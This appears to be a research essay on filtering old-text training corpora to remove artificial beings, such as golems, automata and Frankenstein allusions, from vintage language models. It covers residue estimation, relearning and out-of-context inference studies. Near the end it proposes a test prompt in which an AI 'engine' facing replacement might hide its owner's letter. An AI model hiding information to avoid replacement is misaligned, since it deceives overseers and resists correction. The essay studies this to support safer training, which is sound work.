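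Human reviewers could handle such cases better. The hypothetical classifier described earlier would flag about 5.2 million passages in talkie's corpus. One person reading a passage a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 43 years to check them all. If one in twenty came from philosophical or religious writing, checking only those would take one person a little over two years, which a small team could manage. Reviewers would also need to read the surrounding pages, because a passage that seems to claim a machine can think may be the start of an argument against that claim. They would still disagree fairly often, as the experts who labelled machines for humanness did.

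Removing passages instead of whole books would save most of *Leviathan*, but the Descartes example shows that removing even a short passage can leave a conclusion without its premise. One solution is to keep or remove each argument as a whole. For Descartes, that means keeping or removing most of the later pages of Part V together, including the passages on parrots and the immortality of the soul.

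All these exemptions are a problem because philosophers wrote some of the fullest accounts of artificial minds. A reader could learn more about how an artificial mind might work from the passage by Bonnet that Huxley quotes than from the whole of Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in which Frankenstein refuses to explain how he gave his creature life. Bonnet explains that an automaton could have a memory because its brain would preserve the motions that objects had caused in it. He adds that two automata built to the same design would come to behave differently if they had different experiences.

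Whether this matters depends on why the designer is filtering. If the aim is to keep a model from imitating a rebellious creature, exempting the philosophers' work seems fairly safe, because Bonnet's automaton doesn't resent its maker and Leibniz's mill isn't a character. The exemption also preserves the reasons for doubting that machines think. If the aim is a model with no concept of an artificial agent, the designer would have to remove that work too, and accept a model that knows much less about the human mind.

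## What remains after filtering, and how could anyone tell whether it matters?

Any filter would leave enough in old text for a capable model to form some idea of an artificial agent. It would miss some passages, and other books would allude to the ones it removed. The corpus would still be full of disobedient servants, captive spirits and companies that the law treats as persons. Nobody knows whether such a faint idea would affect a model's behaviour. Training matched models with and without the removed passages could answer that, but reading a sample of the filtered corpus can't.

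### Missed passages

The imagined classifier with 95 percent recall would leave 2,600 target passages in a corpus of talkie's size. These passages would contain 1.3 million tokens, about as many as twelve copies of *Frankenstein*, but would make up only one in every 200,000 tokens in the corpus.

It is hard to say whether a model would learn much from the passages that remain. The largest filtered model in *DETER* caught up on medicine after a tenth as much text, but it received that text all at once after pretraining, which probably teaches a model much more efficiently than scattered mentions do. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that models can learn from short runs of tokens inside otherwise harmless documents, so a single paragraph about a thinking statue in a long sermon might have some effect.

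Some missed passages could be modern. An early version of TypewriterLM could explain the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues identified the *Journal of the House of Representatives* as a likely source. Later volumes had entered their corpus because the catalogue dated the whole series to its first year, 1789. Text about the founding of Czechoslovakia had entered in a similar way, through an annual report on American mineral resources that began in 1882. A late volume of some other long-running journal could just as easily discuss computers, and might describe an artificial mind more plainly than any Victorian text.

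### Reviews and allusions

Removing a famous book does not remove what other people wrote about it. In 1824, the British foreign secretary George Canning argued in Parliament against freeing slaves immediately. He compared a freed slave to the creature in "the splendid fiction of a recent romance", whose hero builds a powerful human form, fails to give it a sense of right and wrong, and recoils from it. The romance is *Frankenstein*, but Canning names neither the book nor its author, so a search for either would miss the passage. TypewriterLM's corpus includes 193 million tokens of parliamentary debates.

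Later writers used "Frankenstein" as an ordinary word for a creation that ruins its maker, or for the maker. A designer could search for the name and remove those sentences too, though this would delete political speeches and newspaper articles on many subjects.

Allusions also give a more hostile picture than the works they refer to. In Shelley's novel, the creature secretly gathers firewood for a poor family and explains at length why he became cruel. A short allusion usually keeps only the part where he turns on his maker. A filter that removed the novel and the golden handmaids but missed the allusions could therefore leave fewer artificial beings in the corpus but a larger share of hostile ones, though nobody has measured this.

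### Servants, spirits and companies

Many characters in old books fill the role of a dangerous machine without being one. In the *Arabian Nights*, the slave of the lamp obeys whoever holds it, so when a magician tricks Aladdin's wife out of the lamp, the spirit carries off Aladdin's palace for its new master. Another spirit, shut in a jar for centuries, has sworn to kill whoever frees him. In Marlowe's *Doctor Faustus*, Faustus gives up his soul in return for twenty-four years of a demon's service.

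Both the strict and broad rules keep these spirits because nobody made them in the sense of the first criterion. The rules also keep Satan in *Paradise Lost*, whom God created but did not build. If a developer told a filtered model that it was a powerful servant bound to obey, a captive spirit would be an obvious character for it to write as. It is unclear whether that would be better than writing as a golem.

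Rebellious human slaves and servants are even more common. A filter can't reasonably remove them, because that would delete much of the writing by and about enslaved people and treat a person's escape from slavery as the same kind of thing as a machine's revolt. A model told that it is an artificial servant could still connect the two, as Frankenstein's creature does when he calls his maker a slave.

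Companies are a stranger case because people did make them. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible". Later judges often quoted him, and Talkie's corpus includes case law. A company has a purpose that its founders wrote down, and it can own property and sue. Courts also developed a doctrine for companies that exceed their charter powers, which is close to the modern idea of misalignment. But a company can only act through people, so it arguably fails the second criterion, as does Hobbes's artificial man, the state, for the same reason.

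A designer who also removed these would have to cut the *Arabian Nights*, Milton and much of commercial law, leaving a corpus that hardly represented the period.

### Rebuilding the idea from its parts

Even if a filter removed all of this, the ideas needed to imagine an artificial being would remain. Old books explain how clocks and looms work, what it is to think and want things, and what a servant owes a master. Whoever first imagined the golden handmaids must have combined such ideas. It is unclear whether a language model could do the same.

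The best-known evidence comes from Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), who tested in *Connecting the Dots* whether models can infer facts that no training document states. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on examples that each gave the distance or direction between an unknown place, with a name like "City 50337", and one known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single example identified the place. After about 5,000 examples for each of five places, the model named the right city 56 percent of the time. It could also often pick out a typical food of the city's country.

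In another task, they trained the model on the inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as adding 14 to a number. The model could then usually write down the function, even though no example had defined it. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that they tried on both models.

Two of the results suggest that rebuilding the idea of an artificial agent would be harder. When the model had to combine functions it had learned separately, it beat the baseline by only 6 percent on composing them and 20 percent on adding or subtracting them. When the examples didn't name the hidden functions, it beat the baseline but still did poorly overall. A model trained on a filtered old corpus would face both difficulties, because it would have to combine several ideas and would have no word for the result.

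The experiment also looks more alarming than it should, because GPT-3.5 had already read a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new label to a familiar city. A filtered model would have no ready-made concept to connect a label to. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complex structures. They add that the many irrelevant documents in real pretraining text could make inference harder, though the text's variety might help.

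Later experiments found similar abilities in newer models. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned descriptions of fictitious chatbots and could then infer which chatbot had produced example answers, but the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to choose risky options and then called themselves risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that learned to use nineteenth-century bird names and began to act more generally as if it came from that century. These results fit the argument from characters, because a few narrow examples brought out a whole character, but the models were modern and already had the character available.

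Current vintage models are weak, so they may not be able to rebuild the idea of artificial beings from the text that remains. A much larger model might, so a filter could become less effective as models improve.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes a related point mathematically. Write $\mathcal{D}_H$ for the harmful training samples and $\Theta$ for the model's parameters after training. If a filter removes every harmful sample and the remaining text is independent of them, then

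$$I(\mathcal{D}_H;\Theta)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The parameters then reveal nothing about the particular samples removed. But the safe text can still teach the model the harmful task. A model trained without *Frankenstein* would similarly know nothing of Shelley's wording, yet it would still know about corpses, electricity and ungrateful sons. Old text doesn't even meet the condition of independence, because people wrote so many reviews and allusions.

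Removing neighbouring subjects as well might help a little. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared two filters on a model trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the tokens, and the strong one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. During further training to restore the lost biology, the weakly filtered model took 325 steps to relearn it and the strongly filtered model took 350. If the same holds for old text, a designer who also removed clockmaking and the philosophy of mind would lose a great deal of material for very little benefit.

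### What comes back in chat training

A model can also learn the idea of artificial beings after pretraining. Levine and colleagues turned talkie into a chat model in three stages, each of which could reintroduce some of that idea.

1. They trained talkie on questions and answers taken from old reference works, including dictionaries and encyclopaedias. An entry on automata would restore some of what a filter had removed, so the designer would have to filter these books too.

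2. Talkie wrote answers to synthetic prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. The training method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Claude Sonnet didn't need to write any of the answers to influence talkie, because each choice moved it towards what a modern assistant considers a good answer.

3. They trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. Even if the training only counted talkie's side, it learned to reply to a modern AI.

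Levine and colleagues admit this modern influence, but it probably reintroduces the manner of a modern assistant rather than a golem or a rebellious engine. A model can learn that manner even if no text explicitly states that such assistants exist. A designer worried about hostile characters might welcome this, but one who wanted a model with no concept of an artificial agent would have trouble claiming success.

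Using only old text doesn't exclude every artificial being either. Luo and colleagues took some of TypewriterLM's practice conversations from old dialogues, including literary exchanges by Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second century. In another of Lucian's dialogues, *The Lover of Lies*, a magician's pupil enchants a pestle to fetch water and can't stop it. When he chops it in two, both halves carry water. A designer would have to check every such source for similar stories.

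Prompts can also reintroduce the idea of artificial beings. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, argue that a date cutoff has to hold for the whole system people use, including its prompts, any documents it looks up and its safety components. They also point out that questioning the model can't prove that nothing has leaked. The same applies to a filter for artificial beings, which is easier to defeat because a user only has to write "you are a machine that can think".

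### Why a clean sample proves little

The obvious way to check a filter is to read some of the text it kept. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random passages and find no targets. If the true share of targets is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting that to 5 percent gives the largest share that the sample leaves reasonably possible:

$$(1-p)^{n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

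With $n = 3000$, the bound is about one in 1,000. A corpus of 520 million passages could therefore contain up to 520,000 targets, ten times as many as the example had before any filtering.

A random sample of 3,000 passages could easily look clean even if no filter had run. If one passage in 10,000 is of the kind the filter is meant to remove, a sample of that size will contain none about 74 percent of the time.

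To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, reviewers would need to label 300,000 passages and find no targets. This would take one person about two and a half working years at a passage a minute, and the bound would still allow up to 5,200 targets. If the reviewers overlooked one target in five, they would need 375,000 passages for the same bound.

A large language model could label the sample more cheaply, but if it wrongly marked one harmless passage in 1,000, it would report about 300 targets in a clean sample of 300,000. People could reread those passages, but they would not see the targets that the model had missed. If a similar model had supplied the filter's labels, the labeling model would probably miss the same targets as the filter. Similarly, DETER acknowledges that its training text and some of its test sets may share blind spots, because the same classifier chose the text and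 defined those sets.

Reviewers could look where misses are more likely, such as among passages that scored just below the classifier's threshold. That would help improve the filter, but it would not find passages that the classifier scored as completely harmless.

### Planting known passages

The designer can estimate recall with less work by planting known targets in the corpus, running the filter and counting how many of them it removes. The designer then deletes any that remain so that they don't enter the training text.

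If the designer plants 300 passages and the filter removes 285, the estimated recall is 95 percent, with a margin of error from about 92 to 97 percent. Reviewers can then estimate how many real targets the filter missed without having to find them. Write $T$ for the number of real targets it removed and $r$ for its recall. The number missed is

$$M = T\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

Estimating $T$ is fairly easy because targets are much more common in the removed text. In the running example, 10,000 removed passages would contain about 94 of them. With $T = 49{,}400$ and $r = 0.95$, $M$ is 2,600.

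This method overestimates recall if the planted passages are easier to find than the real ones. If recall is 95 percent for famous automata but 70 percent for obscure ones, and most real targets are obscure, the filter would have missed about 21,000 passages for the same $T$. The designer should therefore plant passages from forgotten magazines, give them realistic scanning errors, and include allusions like Canning's. People should choose the passages without using the filter, and none should come from its training data. Modern imitations would be a poor substitute because the filter might detect their modern style.

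Planting could also help show how many mentions a model needs. A designer could invent several animals and add passages about them to the training text, with 10 about one, 100 about another and 1,000 about another. If the finished model can describe the animal from 100 passages, then 2,600 missed passages about artificial beings are probably enough to teach it something. Invented animals would be useful because they don't reintroduce the idea that the filter removed.

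### The missing experiment

None of these checks shows whether the residue affects behaviour. Nobody seems to have published a test of how a vintage model behaves when told it is a made thing. The nearest study is probably by Yakura and colleagues, who collected moral judgements from talkie by having it complete sentences. One sentence began with a married woman taking a paying job when her husband can already support the household, and left blanks for a verdict and a reason. They then had 240 people predict and discuss the answers of either talkie or GPT-5.5. Beforehand, people in both groups thought that people a century ago valued kindness and honesty more than people do now. That belief disappeared, on average, in the talkie group and hardly changed in the GPT-5.5 group. The experiment was about how the model affects people, but researchers could also use its sentence completions to study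 the model.

An experiment on filtering would need matched models. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained it on web text. The *talkie 13b* collection from talkie-lm on Hugging Face offers the twin for controlled comparisons. Talkie does worse than the twin on standard tests, and removing questions that would be anachronistic in 1930 roughly halves the gap in knowledge. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad transcription and differences in subject matter explain some of the rest.

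The twin controls for architecture, but its text differs from talkie's in date, style, subject and transcription quality. Yakura and colleagues note that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. A filtering experiment could be much cleaner, because researchers can start from one old corpus and vary only which passages they remove. EleutherAI has already done this with modern text, training 6.9-billion-parameter models that differ only in how strictly, and at which stages, it filtered out material on dangerous biology.

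For old text, at least three models would be necessary, and a fourth would be very useful.

| Model | Artificial beings | Harmless passages the filter flags | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Filtered | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| Random removal | Remove only by chance | Remove only by chance | Remove the same total amount at random |
| Lookalikes removed | Keep | Remove | Keep |

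Comparing the filtered model with the random-removal model shows what the filter does beyond making the corpus smaller. The random removal should take as much text from each decade and type of source as the filter does, so that it doesn't, for example, remove more newspapers than the filter.

The fourth model matters because more than 99 percent of what the imagined classifier removes is harmless. If the filtered model behaved differently, the cause could be the loss of Descartes and sermons about the soul rather than the loss of golems. Comparing the filtered model with the fourth one isolates the effect of removing artificial beings. A large language model and human reviewers would first have to separate the flagged passages about artificial beings from the lookalikes.

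Training four models of TypewriterLM's size would take about a fifth more computation than training talkie once. The designer should train each version at least twice with different random seeds, which Tice and colleagues didn't have the resources to do.

### Tests a weak model can take

Vintage models do badly on many tests because they can't follow the instructions. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930, with nearly all the correct answers taken from texts of the time. It scored open models by which answer each model assigned the highest probability. On questions with missing phrases or sentences, talkie's base model got 39.5 percent right and its modern twin 18.2 percent. But when talkie had to write its own answers, it scored only 1.5 on those questions, compared with 93.0 for GPT-6 Astra. Anyone testing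 filtered models should therefore compare answer probabilities wherever possible.

Random guessing isn't a suitable baseline for such tests. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave language models a date and asked whether American economic growth had been above 2 percent in that quarter. They scored the answers using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some models trained mostly on text from before those quarters still scored as high as 0.64, because they had general expectations about different dates and periods. A filtered model could likewise guess from how stories usually go that a clay man turns on his maker. Only a comparison with its twins on the same questions would show what it had learned from the removed passages.

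**Surprise.** Luo and colleagues built HISTORY-EVENT, a set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, to test whether models respect their cutoff dates. Like Levine and colleagues, they measure surprise in bits per byte. TypewriterLM's average rises from 1.235 before its cutoff to 1.604 after it. The same measure would work on unseen old passages about artificial beings. Write $s_F$ for the filtered model's average and $s_R$ for the random-removal model's. To allow for general differences in quality, the designer would subtract the gap on ordinary passages:

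$$d=\left(s_F^{\text{target}}-s_R^{\text{target}}\right)-\left(s_F^{\text{ordinary}}-s_R^{\text{ordinary}}\right)$$

If $d$ is close to zero, the filter has hardly changed how well the model predicts such passages. This test should use versions of the models from before chat training, because one version of that training raised TypewriterLM's figures by more than half.

HISTORY-EVENT also tests recall by asking models to explain an event and give its year. Its strict standard requires the right year and correct information that wasn't in the question, while its relaxed standard requires only the information. Under the strict standard, the chat version of talkie recalled 34.5 percent of events from before its cutoff, TypewriterLM's best version recalled 6.2 percent, and TimeCapsuleLLM, with 1.2 billion parameters, recalled none. A designer could ask about Talos or the golem in the same way.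 But a model that recalls so few real events might know nothing about golems even without a filter, so a failure could be attributed to the filter only if an otherwise identical model trained without it succeeded.

Recall should also be tested after chat training. Talkie's base model scored 2.9 percent, so a test before chat training missed most of what the model could recall. The share of events after its cutoff that it showed some knowledge of also rose after the training, from 0.3 to 0.9 percent.

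**Character.** The most important test is whether the model responds differently when a prompt describes it as an artificial being. A prompt could say, "You are the engine that answers Mr. Hale's letters. He writes that he means to replace you." The designer would compare the model's probabilities for two replies of similar length and style, one in which the engine helps with the replacement and one in which it hides the letter, then repeat the test with "clerk" in place of "engine". If the argument from characters is right, the relative probability of hiding the letter should be higher for the engine than for the clerk in the unfiltered model, and this difference should be smaller in the filtered model.

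The designer would need many such prompts, covering several kinds of made thing without mentioning computers. Sentence completions like those of Yakura and colleagues could supplement them. Those researchers chose coherent answers that participants had a chance of guessing. That suited their purpose, but a test of the model itself should count every answer it gives.

**Relearning.** Finally, the designer could train copies of the filtered model on a few of the removed passages and measure how quickly they match the model trained on unfiltered text. Very fast relearning would suggest that the filtered model had already learned most of the concept of an artificial being, or could easily build it from other text.

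### How much residue is too much?

On one view, any residue defeats the purpose of filtering, because a model either has the concept of an artificial agent or doesn't. A few clear passages might be enough to teach it, and a capable model could fill in the rest from what it knows about minds and machines. This seems basically right if the designer wants to remove the concept. Too much of the residue consists of ordinary ideas that no filter can remove, and any conversation about what the model is would supply whatever was missing.

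Underwood and colleagues argue that historical models must lose some of their purity to talk to people today, and that the first convincing ones may come from more reflection rather than more ignorance. If so, a model that understands what artificial agents are and can think about how they should behave might be a better aim than one that has never heard of them.

The other view is that filtering only needs to make the idea of an artificial being rarer and fainter. A character that appears in one passage in 200,000 should have less influence than one that appears in one in 10,000, and if the goal is only to change behaviour, the model doesn't need to be ignorant. Tice and colleagues' results partly support this, since their filter reduced harmful choices even though the model could still understand questions about AI systems.

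But how often the bad characters appear in the whole corpus may matter less than what else the model could draw on. If nearly all the made things with minds in the remaining text are brief allusions to a monster, a model that learns it is a made thing may still take on the monster's character, however rarely the monster appears. It could also draw on captive spirits or rebellious servants instead. The character test would help decide between these possibilities. If the difference between engine and clerk disappeared in the filtered model, but the model relearned the golem from a handful of passages, the filter would have been useful even though it failed to remove the concept.
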